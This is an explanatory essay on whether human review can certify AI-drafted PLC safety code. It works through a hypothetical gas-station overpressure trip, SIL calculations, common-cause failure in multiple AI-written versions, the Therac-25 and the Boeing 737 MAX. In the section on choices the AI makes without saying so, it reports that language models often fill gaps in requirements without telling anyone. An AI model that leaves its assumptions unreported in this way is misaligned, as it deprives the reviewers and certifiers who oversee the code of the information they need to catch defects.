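# Whether human review can certify the safety of AI-generated code in critical infrastructure

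## The claim, and the systems it is about

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and breakers. PLCs run much of the world's critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, gas, transport and nuclear systems whose failure endangers life or essential services. Engineers used to write all PLC programs by hand. Since about 2023, large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have also been drafting them from descriptions in ordinary language.

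A common reassurance is that once a qualified person has reviewed the final code and locked it, so that nobody can change it without a controlled procedure, it no longer matters who or what wrote it. Armenta, in *AI-Generated Code*, an article for the engineering site Control.com, writes that the same design reviews and acceptance tests apply whether a person or an AI produced the program, and that the engineer remains responsible. TrustInSoft, a company that sells code analysis, writes in its blog post *Acceleration Does Not Replace Verification* that mathematical analysis tools "do not care who wrote the code".

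### An overpressure trip at a gas station

A hypothetical but typical pressure-reducing station passes gas from a high-pressure transmission line into the lower-pressure network that feeds a town. A control PLC continually adjusts a regulating valve to hold the outlet pressure steady. If that valve sticks open, gas at pipeline pressure can burst pipes downstream, so a separate PLC can close a second valve to shut off the gas. Closing that valve is a safety function, an action that brings the plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Engineers call this protection, as opposed to control. The difference matters when judging code because control code is always in use, so its mistakes tend to show early, while protection code may not be needed for years, and a mistake in it can stay hidden for as long.

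An AI has drafted this station's protection program, about 300 lines of code that read three pressure sensors and close the valve when two of the three read high. Engineers call such an automatic shutdown a trip. Because the program requires two high readings, one faulty sensor cannot cut off the town's gas by sticking high or prevent a trip by sticking low.

The PLC runs the program in a loop. It scans all its input signals, executes the logic, writes its outputs and starts again, for example every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, *Spec2Control*, 2025). Comparing three numbers with a limit and counting votes takes perhaps a dozen lines. The other lines handle alarms, maintenance bypasses, implausible sensor readings and the reset after a trip. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and helps write IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety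 systems, stresses that much of a safety program consists of this surrounding logic. He adds that the maker of a safety PLC usually supplies blocks such as the two-out-of-three voter, and the programmer connects them. The AI therefore mostly has to get the surrounding logic right.

A system like this can have random faults, which come from wear, as when sensors drift, wires corrode or valves seize. Engineers can estimate the rates of these faults and guard against them with spares, which is why the system has three sensors. It can also have systematic faults, which are mistakes in the specification, the design or the code, and these cause failure every time the triggering conditions occur. Code does not wear out, so all the faults in a program are systematic.

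Random and systematic failures can combine. Pressure sensors commonly send a current of between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a reading of zero suggests a broken wire. Suppose the AI's draft treats zero as very low pressure. With one wire broken, the other two sensors can still trip the valve. With two broken, the remaining sensor can't supply the two votes needed, so the valve stays open at any pressure. Although the wires break at random, the missing check is a systematic fault, so a spare PLC running the same program would fail at the same moment. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal recommends testing for this case by feeding the program a zero-milliamp signal.

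### AI that writes code and AI that runs in the plant

Once an engineer has saved the 300 lines, they run without any AI. The saved program produces the same outputs whenever its inputs and stored values are the same, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

An AI model that works inside a running plant is a different case. Emerson (2026) announced five AI agents for its power and water control systems. The agents monitor the plant continuously and recommend actions, for instance when a steam turbine's start-up sequence stalls, and an operator approves each action. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, wrote guidance with seven partner agencies on this kind of use. They warn that a model's accuracy can drift as the plant changes and that its decisions are hard to audit, and they conclude that language models "almost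 certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. Drift does not affect frozen code, so this warning is not by itself an argument against the 300 lines. The guidance also covers AI that updates control logic while the plant runs. The reassurance does not apply to a program that can be rewritten this way, because the program has not been locked.

### How much control code AI now writes

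Nobody appears to have published a count, but vendors' statements, a few engineering studies and a survey together leave little doubt that the practice is common.

Siemens' *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering* describes an agent that writes PLC code, creates test routines and fixes compile errors. Siemens says that more than 100 companies in 19 countries use it, and that their engineers "are reviewing output, rather than building from scratch". Schneider Electric says that its own PLC Code Generation Copilot can cut development time by 30 to 50%. Both companies are promoting their own products, and neither shows how it measured these figures. Schneider Electric also says that its early experiments with general-purpose models produced boilerplate that no real plant could use, so it constrains its tool with validated code libraries, hardware limits and knowledge of the customer's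 application. Human experts then review the logic and feed corrections back, and "oversight over automation" is one of the company's three stated principles. In both companies' accounts, the engineer's main contribution has moved from writing code to reviewing it, so assurance depends more on the review than it did before.

The engineering studies give firmer numbers. Koziolek and his co-authors work for ABB, which makes control systems for power stations, refineries and steel mills. They had a language model, GPT-5, turn written plant descriptions into control diagrams. Across 65 test cases, it got 98.6% of the main connections right and saved an estimated 94 to 96% of the labour, and ABB is building the method into its commercial tools. That is an excellent draft for ordinary engineering, but reviewers still need to catch the remaining errors. The paper's worked example has 32 connections,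 and if each had an independent 1.4% chance of being wrong, a little over a third of such diagrams would contain at least one error. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, so the error rate is probably out of date.

Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, used their AI assistant to write a program for a machine that sorts coloured discs at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany. An engineer triggered the compilation and then confirmed the loading onto a real PLC. Besides giving the model lists of signals and labels, the researchers had to explain the machine's physical layout, such as where the magazines stood and in what order the discs passed the actuators. They have not yet measured how often the resulting code is correct, and they note that code can compile without being correct.

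The broadest evidence comes from a survey by the security company RunSafe Security (2025) of more than 200 people in the US, the UK and Germany who work on embedded systems (computers built into equipment) in critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports that more than 80% use AI in their development work and 83% have put AI-generated code into production, some of them only in limited cases. The 83% is weak evidence of how much such code there is, because "embedded" covers medical devices and vehicles as well as PLCs, and only 19% named code generation as a use, compared with 28% for testing. More relevant to the reassurance, 96% were confident that their existing tools would find the vulnerabilities in AI-generated code.

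Companies keep introducing new products. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) reports a demonstration in Washington at the start of December 2026, with a commercial release expected early in 2027. The companies gave no results for code quality or safety validation.

None of this evidence is specifically about protection code. Marszal had not yet tried an AI coding tool on a safety PLC when he discussed this, though he called its arrival there "absolutely inevitable". One obstacle he saw was that engineers mostly program safety PLCs in diagrams, while language models work best with text, but any diagram can be described in text. Using AI to draft the code for an overpressure trip is therefore a small step beyond the documented practice, and it will probably happen soon.

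### Review, verification, validation and certification

People often use these four words as if they were one.

Review means people reading both the code and its documents to find defects. IEC 61511 requires a competent reviewer who took no part in the original development. At the gas station, a second engineer would read the 300 lines and the written requirements, looking for defects such as the missing check on zero milliamps.

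Verification is broader than review, which is only one way to check that the output of a development step meets the requirements set by the previous step. According to Kenexis, the standard also requires analysis, simulation and testing, along with evidence that the program does everything intended and nothing unintended. Marszal favours letting AI write the scripts that run the tests, arguing that a script is fixed "code that you can check". This is the same reassurance, applied to the tests.

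Validation checks that the finished system does what the plant needs. Suppose the requirements document gives a trip pressure too high for the old iron pipes downstream. A program that trips at that pressure passes verification, and the pipes still burst. Validation should catch the error if someone checks the system against the pipes and not only against the document.

Certification is a decision by an authorised body or person to formally declare that the evidence supports using the system for a stated purpose. If a reviewer reports finding no problems after two days of reading the code, the certifier still has to decide whether that report and the other evidence on file justify relying on the valve to protect a town.

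### What the claim gets right, and what it leaves open

The claim is strongest in a thought experiment where a veteran engineer and an AI independently write the same 300 lines, character for character. Whichever copy is loaded into the station's PLC, the same sequence of pressure readings produces the same outputs, so both copies would allow the same accidents. The program's safety depends only on the program itself and the PLC, sensors, valve and pipes around it. The reassurance is therefore true as a claim about the program, because a reviewed and locked program behaves the same whoever wrote it.

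A certifier needs grounds for believing that a program is safe, and has no second copy, known to be good, to compare it with. The evidence consists of what the reviewers found, the test results, perhaps a mathematical proof, and how the code was produced. The claim that human review is enough implies that how the code was produced no longer matters as evidence once a qualified person has read it. That would follow if review found every defect. If review misses some, the number that remain depends partly on how many there were to begin with, and the way people or machines produced the code is evidence about that.

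Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that a program's source code is fully visible, and that 300 lines is not much to read. A steel bolt, by contrast, can hide a flaw inside the metal, so a buyer wants to know which mill it came from. How far this reply succeeds depends on how well people read code, which is an empirical question.

Some industry practice already treats the origin of code as evidence. Under IEC 61511, a library block such as the two-out-of-three voter needs what Kenexis calls a "justified pedigree", for instance a record of prior use, before a programmer reuses it. *Application Development and Testing*, Rockwell Automation's guide to programming its safety PLCs, calls for a review of the safety logic and a separate validation. It also recommends that somebody trained and experienced in safety applications write the program.

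Ladkin (2025) goes much further in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety specialists. Asked whether code developed by a language model could satisfy the safety standards, he says the quick answer is "no". IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets more than 50 documentation requirements for software, and he expects that nobody would believe a model that claimed to have met them. His argument is convincing when a model produces the code and paperwork alone, but weaker when human engineers take an AI draft into a properly documented process, as at the gas station.

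Human engineering work is also less orderly than the standards suggest. Marszal says that in the firms that build these systems, the person who writes the code has very likely written the specification too, and may have wired the cabinet. In *Culture Clashes*, a study of language models in safety-critical engineering, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn against both over-relying on the tools and rejecting them without good reason. Engineers will over-rely on them if they assume that, because AI authorship doesn't in itself make code more dangerous, it also makes no difference to the evidence that the code is safe. They will reject the tools without good reason if they think AI authorship does make the code itself more dangerous.

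That leaves three answers to test. The first is that only the finished product matters, so a good enough examination of the locked code can establish whether it is safe. The second, held by the UK's nuclear regulator, is that a certifier also needs evidence of how the code was produced. The third and most radical is that human review gives little assurance, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

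## Deciding how much safety the code has to carry

Whether a review of the 300 lines is good enough depends partly on how often the program may fail, which engineers should settle before anyone writes the code. They work out how the plant could hurt people, decide how often they can tolerate each kind of accident, and divide the work of preventing it among separate protections. A program that fails once in 200 emergencies may be good enough for one gas station but fifty times too unreliable for the one next door, and a reviewer can't tell from the code which station it is for.

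### From a tolerable accident rate to a SIL

The work starts with a hazard study, in which people who know the plant go through it part by part and ask what happens if each part sticks, leaks or loses power. At the gas station, they find that the regulating valve can stick open and let pipeline pressure through. Suppose they expect this once in 10 years, a rate of 0.1 a year. Each occurrence places a demand on the protection.

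The company then decides, within any limits its regulator sets, how rare a burst pipe has to be. Suppose it chooses 10⁻⁵ a year for each station, or once in 100,000 years. At that rate, a company with 1,000 stations would still expect one burst every century.

A burst needs both a demand and a failure of the protection, so

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a safety function fails when it is called on. With 0.1 demands a year and a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁵ a year, the protection as a whole needs a pfd of 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands.

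The program doesn't have to achieve this alone. Suppose the station also has a mechanical relief valve, in which the gas pushes against a spring and escapes into the air once the pressure is high enough. The valve uses no electricity, sensors or software. Engineers call each separate protection a layer. If the valve sticks on one demand in 50, its pfd is 0.02. If the two layers fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their pfds. The program then needs a pfd of 0.005, because 0.02 × 0.005 = 10⁻⁴.

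IEC 61508 sorts such figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that the plant calls on no more than about once a year, the bands are:

| Level | pfd | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

At 0.005, the overpressure trip falls in SIL 2. The standard recommends stricter programming and review methods at higher levels. The 0.005 has to cover failures in the sensors, the PLC and the shut-off valve as well as the code. The arithmetic here assigns the whole allowance to the code, so the code's actual limit would be lower.

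A program that always does the same thing with the same inputs can still have a probability of failure, because its inputs depend on chance events in the plant. If two sensor wires were broken in one overpressure event out of 200, the AI draft's missing zero-milliamp check would by itself use up the program's entire allowance.

### When the code has to do it alone

Without the relief valve, the program alone must achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁴. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023, due for review in December 2026), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets this as the lowest pfd that a plant's operator can claim for any single computer-based safety system. The figure lies on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and ONR expects SIL 4 methods from anyone who claims it. ONR doesn't regulate gas stations, but its reasons for the limit don't depend on radiation, so they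 apply there too.

ONR's sources for the limit include *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report by a study group that advised the UK government on nuclear safety. The group warned that engineers should expect design mistakes even in small, simple programs. A steel beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that works at one pressure can fail at a slightly different one, so a successful test of a program is weaker evidence about untested cases. The group concluded that nobody can demonstrate more than modest reliability for software, and that engineers should design plants that need no more than that.

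Unless the operator makes a robust case for a lower figure, ONR's inspectors assume that a computer-based system has a pfd of about 0.3, far worse than 10⁻⁴. At that rate, the system may fail nearly one in three times it is needed. ONR leaves open the possibility that better software engineering could one day justify a pfd below 10⁻⁴.

An operator who lacks a mechanical valve might try to make up the missing reliability by combining several weaker systems. Suppose the station's control PLC has its own high-pressure limit, a monitoring computer raises an alarm, and a third system can throttle the flow from a remote control room. If the company claims a pfd of 0.1 for each, their combined pfd is 10⁻³, and the trip program needs a pfd of only 0.1. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of this, because the same software fault may be in several of the systems. It wants the combined claim for such low-integrity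 systems to be no better than about 0.1. Under that rule, the trip program would still need a pfd of 10⁻³.

### A second program as the backup

Since AI has made programs cheap to write, a company might replace the relief valve with a second PLC running a second AI-drafted program, so that either PLC can shut off the gas. If the backup program has the same pfd as the relief valve, 0.02, the calculated risk stays the same.

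But the programs may share a mistake. Suppose that in 10% of the main program's failures the backup fails for the same reason, and that in the other 90% it fails only by coincidence, 2% of the time. The chance that both fail on a demand is

0.005 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁴,

about six times the target. Most of this comes from the shared mistakes. Even a backup that never failed for reasons of its own would leave a joint pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate protections at once.

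| Share of the main program's failures with a common cause | Joint pfd | Expected time between bursts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 years |
| 1% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 67,000 years |
| 10% | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 17,000 years |
| All | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 2,000 years |

An overlap of just 1% puts the station 50% above its target. To measure an overlap that small, engineers would have to watch the main program fail hundreds of times, and a program that failed so often would be useless as protection. Butler and Finelli of NASA made the general point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at very high reliability, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

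### How often separately written programs fail together

People have tested the assumption at lower reliability. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work with each other. The programs use radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were 327 to 1,004 lines long, so the shortest were about as long as the gas station's.

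Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If failures had been independent, the expected number of inputs on which at least two programs failed would have been about 127, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

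About half the faults involved two or more programs. One task, for example, was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and a second fail on 37. The first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs, so it would have been useless as a backup for the second against that fault.

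Similar training doesn't seem to explain the overlap, since each of the shared faults Knight and Leveson had analysed turned up at both universities. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places. They had tested one problem, mostly with inexperienced programmers, and concluded only that the gain from having several versions may be smaller than the multiplication predicts, not that several versions are never worth having.

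Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI. They used 23 models, run through five coding tools, with three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200-test screen, and 27 of the 48 then ran on a million inputs without a failure. The 48 averaged 387 failures each, against about 700 for the students' programs, though Shape of Code points out that later experiments with people also had far fewer errors than the 1986 one.

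The AI programs still tended to fail on the same inputs. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, when about 5 would be expected. Much of this overlap came from one geometry mistake. The smallest circle that encloses three points is not always the circle that passes through all three, and many of the programs computed the wrong one. Changing the tool or the language did not reliably help. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. For such a pair, the 10% overlap assumed for the gas station would be far too low.

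Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend using several versions, and their results give some support. When they took a majority vote within every possible trio of programs, average failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made. The geometry mistake presumably remained, because 419 is also the number of shared failures in each language.

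In the most systematic study so far, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. In about 66% of pairs, the two programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, meaning inputs at the limits of what the problem permits, the share was about 72%. This is a problem for protection code, much of which handles extremes such as a dead sensor or a reading right at the trip limit.

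Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much redundancy helped. Majority voting among five programs raised the share that were fully correct from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected gain. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. A company that wants a backup program should therefore use a different model rather than reword the request to the same one. Even so, no combination in the study beat the strongest model alone.

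It is unclear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. In Nogueira's coding study, the stronger models' mistakes overlapped less with those of the others, but the largest models were not among the twelve tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed more often. Nogueira's study is closer to PLC programming, but neither study settles the question for today's best models.

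Models probably make some of the same mistakes because they share training data. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven older models completed code in places where programmers had once made mistakes, and 44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), by contrast, found that the types of error varied strongly among seven models, across 86,726 faulty programs. But those programs failed to compile or crashed when run, so an engineer would notice most of them at once. Knight and Leveson had already suggested that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. If so, the errors that reach a reviewer are more alike than the errors models make in general.

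None of these experiments paired an AI-written program with a human-written one. If the company insisted on two programs at the gas station, that pairing would be the obvious choice, but nobody has shown how much it would help.

### Removing the hardware: the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents, and their 1993 account is still the standard one.

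The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger beam at a metal target, which a turntable first had to move into place. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented the strong beam from firing when the turntable was in the wrong position. The makers left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on its software, parts of which they had reused from earlier machines.

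If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software could miss the change. The machine then fired the strong beam with no target in the way. After the accidents, a physicist in Chicago found that the Therac-20's software had the same fault. On that machine, the fault had blown fuses but hurt nobody, because the hardware stopped the beam.

The same mistake was therefore a nuisance on the Therac-20 but lethal on the Therac-25. Years of use on the Therac-20 had also made the software look safer than it was, because the interlocks hid its failures. The makers' 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, which is ten million times lower than the lowest figure ONR would now accept for any computer-based system.

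### A backup with no computer in it

Where a nuclear plant needs different systems for its most important safety functions and one of them uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without a computer, so that the two can't share a software fault.

The precedent is Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast. Its reactor protection needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, a thousand times lower than the limit for one computer-based system. The operator typically claimed 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary one, and could multiply them because the secondary system was simple hardware. For two complex computer systems, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation says that proving independence "remains an open question despite significant research". Littlewood and his co-authors called extreme reliability claims "not believable" when they depend on two programs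 failing independently.

ONR allows exceptions, case by case, if the operator examines everything that could make both computer systems fail. For ONR, software diversity covers the processor's instruction set, the programming language, the support software, the design and all the staff involved. Two AI-drafted programs fall well short of that if they start from the same requirements document and run on the same make of PLC.

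At the gas station, the relief valve is the least reliable protection, failing four times as often as the program. It still reduces the chance that all the protections fail by a factor of 50, because a stuck spring and a missing line of code have so little in common. Bye (2026) makes a related suggestion in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a conference paper on nuclear safety, that the safety claim for an AI system can rest on a traditional system working in parallel. Suppose the gas company fitted two relief valves. If they failed independently, their joint pfd would be 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the program would need a pfd of only 0.25, close to what ONR grants a computer without any special case. Two valves of the same make can also share a cause of failure, such as dirt in the gas or a careless fitter, so the company would have to check for that before multiplying their pfds.

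### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the nine agencies that advised against letting language models make safety decisions in running plants also ask owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. They say owners who do use AI should build in a fallback to traditional automation or manual control, and decide beforehand how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the switch. They also recommend that the plant's safety procedures cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how staff would bypass or replace it, but all of these recommendations are voluntary.

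These recommendations don't apply directly to the saved trip program. They would apply if the company let an AI system adjust the regulating valve, which would also affect what the trip program has to achieve. Suppose the AI made overpressure happen once a year instead of once in 10 years. To keep bursts at 10⁻⁵ a year, the protection as a whole would need a pfd of 10⁻⁵. Even with the relief valve, the trip program would need a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. The old review would no longer be enough, even though the program's code hadn't changed.

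### What good design cannot excuse

A relief valve lowers the standard the code has to meet, but does not remove it. Suppose the company skipped the review because of the valve, and the program turned out never to trip. One overpressure event in 50 would then burst a pipe. That would happen once in 500 years, which is 200 times the tolerable rate.

The relief valve also can't prevent a program from shutting off the gas when the pressure is normal. In winter that would leave a town without heating, and engineers might have to visit every house before they could safely restore the supply. ONR treats this kind of false operation as an event that can start an accident. A reviewer therefore has to look for code that trips when it shouldn't as well as code that fails to trip.

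The calculation also holds only while the relief valve is in service. If a maintenance crew isolates the valve for a month and the company neither shuts the station down nor adds other protection, the program is the only protection during that time, and its pfd is fifty times too high.

Finally, layers that share no parts can still fail together if their settings depend on the same wrong number. If the hazard study overstated the pressure that the old iron pipes can bear, engineers would set both the relief valve's spring and the program's limit too high, and neither the valve nor the program would act before the pipes burst.

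## Defects that enter before the final review

The overstated pipe pressure from the hazard study would appear as the same number in the requirements and the code, so a final reviewer who compares them would have no reason to object. Other defects are easier to see, depending on how they got in. Someone may write a wrong requirement or forget to write one. The AI may fill a gap in the requirements without telling anybody, or it may make a mistake in the code. If the same AI also writes the tests, it may repeat the mistake there, and the test will pass.

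### Wrong and missing requirements

A standard reference on why control systems fail is HSE's *Out of control* (2003). HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain. It traced 34 incidents back to the stage of work in which the primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the shares, and the numbers of incidents follow from them:

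| Stage where the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The design and implementation category includes mistakes in both code and hardware design. So a reviewer who found every mistake in the original code, but took the specification as given, would have removed the primary cause of at most five of the 34 incidents.

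Even in a random sample of 34 incidents, the true share of incidents caused by bad specifications could lie anywhere between about 30 and 60%. This sample wasn't random, because the booklet uses its cases to show that simple precautions would have prevented them. The analysis dates from the first edition in 1995, although HSE maintains that the findings still hold. It is good evidence that bad specifications are a leading cause of failure, but weak evidence for the exact figure of 44%, and it predates AI-written code by decades.

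O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, part of the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes a plant that had a low-pressure alarm on its firefighting water so that staff could switch to another supply if the first one failed. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but the pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The designers had asked for a measurement of pressure when they wanted to know whether water was available.

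The gas station could fail in the same way if its three sensors connect to the pipe through one small valve and a fitter leaves that valve shut. All three sensors would keep reading the normal pressure of the trapped gas while the pressure in the pipe rose, and the program would contain no errors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. People wrote MCAS without help from language models, and the software met its requirements.

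The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, so they tend to lift the nose when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal tail whenever a sensor showed too steep an angle. The aircraft carries two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the aircraft that crashed in 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. When the pilots corrected this with the switches on their control columns, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

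Boeing's decisive mistakes were assumptions about the whole system, including the pilots. Its engineers assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it within seconds, so they rated the movement as too mild a hazard to need a second sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the failed sensor that would cause the movement. In the real flights, the failed sensor also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, so the pilots faced several alarms at once.

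A reader of the MCAS code could have seen that it used only one sensor, but would have recognised this as a defect only by questioning a hazard rating in another document and the guess about pilots' reaction times that the rating relied on. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

The MAX also had an ordinary software defect. A warning that the two sensors disagreed should have worked on every aircraft, but it worked only on those with an optional display. Comparing software with its requirements can reveal such a defect. Boeing found this one in 2017, before either crash, but postponed the repair.

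### Choices the AI makes without saying so

A requirements document never settles everything, so somebody has to decide the rest. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that AI coding removes the intermediate steps at which people used to notice gaps and negotiate about them. A human programmer who doesn't know how long pressure must stay high before a valve closes can ask the process engineer. A language model can ask too, but it often picks a value without asking.

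*AssumptionMiner* (2026) looked for such choices in 180 pieces of AI-written code. Every task contained at least two, and the average was 3.8. Finding these choices, including how to check inputs, handle errors and store data, required inspecting the code.

At the gas regulating station, the AI might make the program wait two seconds before it shuts off the gas, so that a brief spike in pressure doesn't cut off the town's supply. The reviewer will see this delay in the code but can't tell from the code whether the pipes can withstand it, because that depends on how fast the pressure rises when the regulating valve sticks open.

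The state of the program at start-up is harder to see. In the standard PLC languages, a variable starts at zero or "false" unless the programmer gives it another value. Suppose the program records a trip by setting a variable to "true", and a power cut resets it to "false". When the power returns, the valve may open again before anyone finds out why the pressure was high. The AI made this choice by omission, so the reviewer has no line of code to question.

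Asking a model for several drafts may not expose the gaps in a vague request, because the drafts can all make the same wrong assumption. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether vague requests produce differing programs, using Python exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. One exercise asked for the largest value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. The intended answer was the largest whole number, but the models kept returning the largest number of any kind.

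Models settled on a single wrong interpretation like this in about 3% of the tasks in one standard collection, 11% in another and 32% in a third. When the researchers made the descriptions in the second collection vaguer, the share rose above 50%. All three models are more than a year old and the exercises did not involve PLCs, so little can be inferred from these rates about a gas station in late 2026.

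The statistical limit on comparing drafts applies to any model, however good. The number of drafts to compare is

k = log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up,

where ε is the share of future drafts that might still behave differently, and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong about that. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, k is 29. If 29 drafts all behave alike, an engineer can be 95% confident that at most one draft in ten would behave differently. The agreement gives no information about whether the shared behaviour is the right one.

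### A sensor that fails low

Suppose the gas station's requirements say that the valve must close when at least two of the three sensors read above 4 bar. They say nothing about a sensor that has failed. Each sensor sends 4 milliamps at zero pressure and 20 milliamps at 8 bar, so the AI writes

pressure = (current − 4) / 2.

A broken wire gives 0 milliamps, which the formula turns into −2 bar. No pipe can have that pressure, because even a perfect vacuum is only about −1 bar on this scale. As a human programmer might, the AI also adds a line that replaces negative pressures with zero, so that tiny sensor errors don't appear as negative numbers on the operator's display. But this line also changes the −2 bar reading to zero, which removes the only sign that the wire has broken.

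The draft then passes every check. Each of the three sensors can read high or normal, so the AI writes tests for all eight combinations, and the program passes them. The reviewer finds code for every requirement and a reason for every line, and the line that removes negative pressures looks like routine cleanup. A reviewer who has worked with these sensors may still ask what happens at 0 milliamps, and the zero-milliamp test that Marszal recommends would expose the defect. But the reviewer would have to think of this from experience with broken wires, because the requirements don't cover them.

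How much the defect matters depends on what the sensors share. Suppose each wire breaks independently once in 50 years, and nobody notices until a yearly test. Each sensor is then dead 1% of the time on average. Because broken wires accumulate until the test, at least two sensors are dead together about 0.04% of the time, well below the program's allowance of 0.005, or 0.5%.

Now suppose that all three sensors draw their power from one supply, which fails once in 20 years. On average it stays dead for half a year before the test, so the trip is out of action for

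0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025,

or 2.5% of the time. This is five times the whole allowance.

A hazard analysis of the trip system would catch the problem, because it starts from the equipment rather than the requirements document. Before anyone writes code, the team takes each sensor and asks what the valve will do if the sensor reads too high, reads too low, freezes or loses power. When the team considers two sensors reading zero, it sees that the valve would stay open and that a requirement is missing.

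It then has to decide what the requirement should be. If the program counts a dead sensor as a vote to trip, a power supply failure closes the valve immediately, and the town loses its gas unnecessarily about once in 20 years. If the program raises an alarm instead, and an engineer repairs the supply within a day, the trip is out of action only about 0.014% of the time. The alarm is the better choice if the company can get someone there within a day, even in a snowstorm, which neither the AI nor the reviewer can determine from the code.

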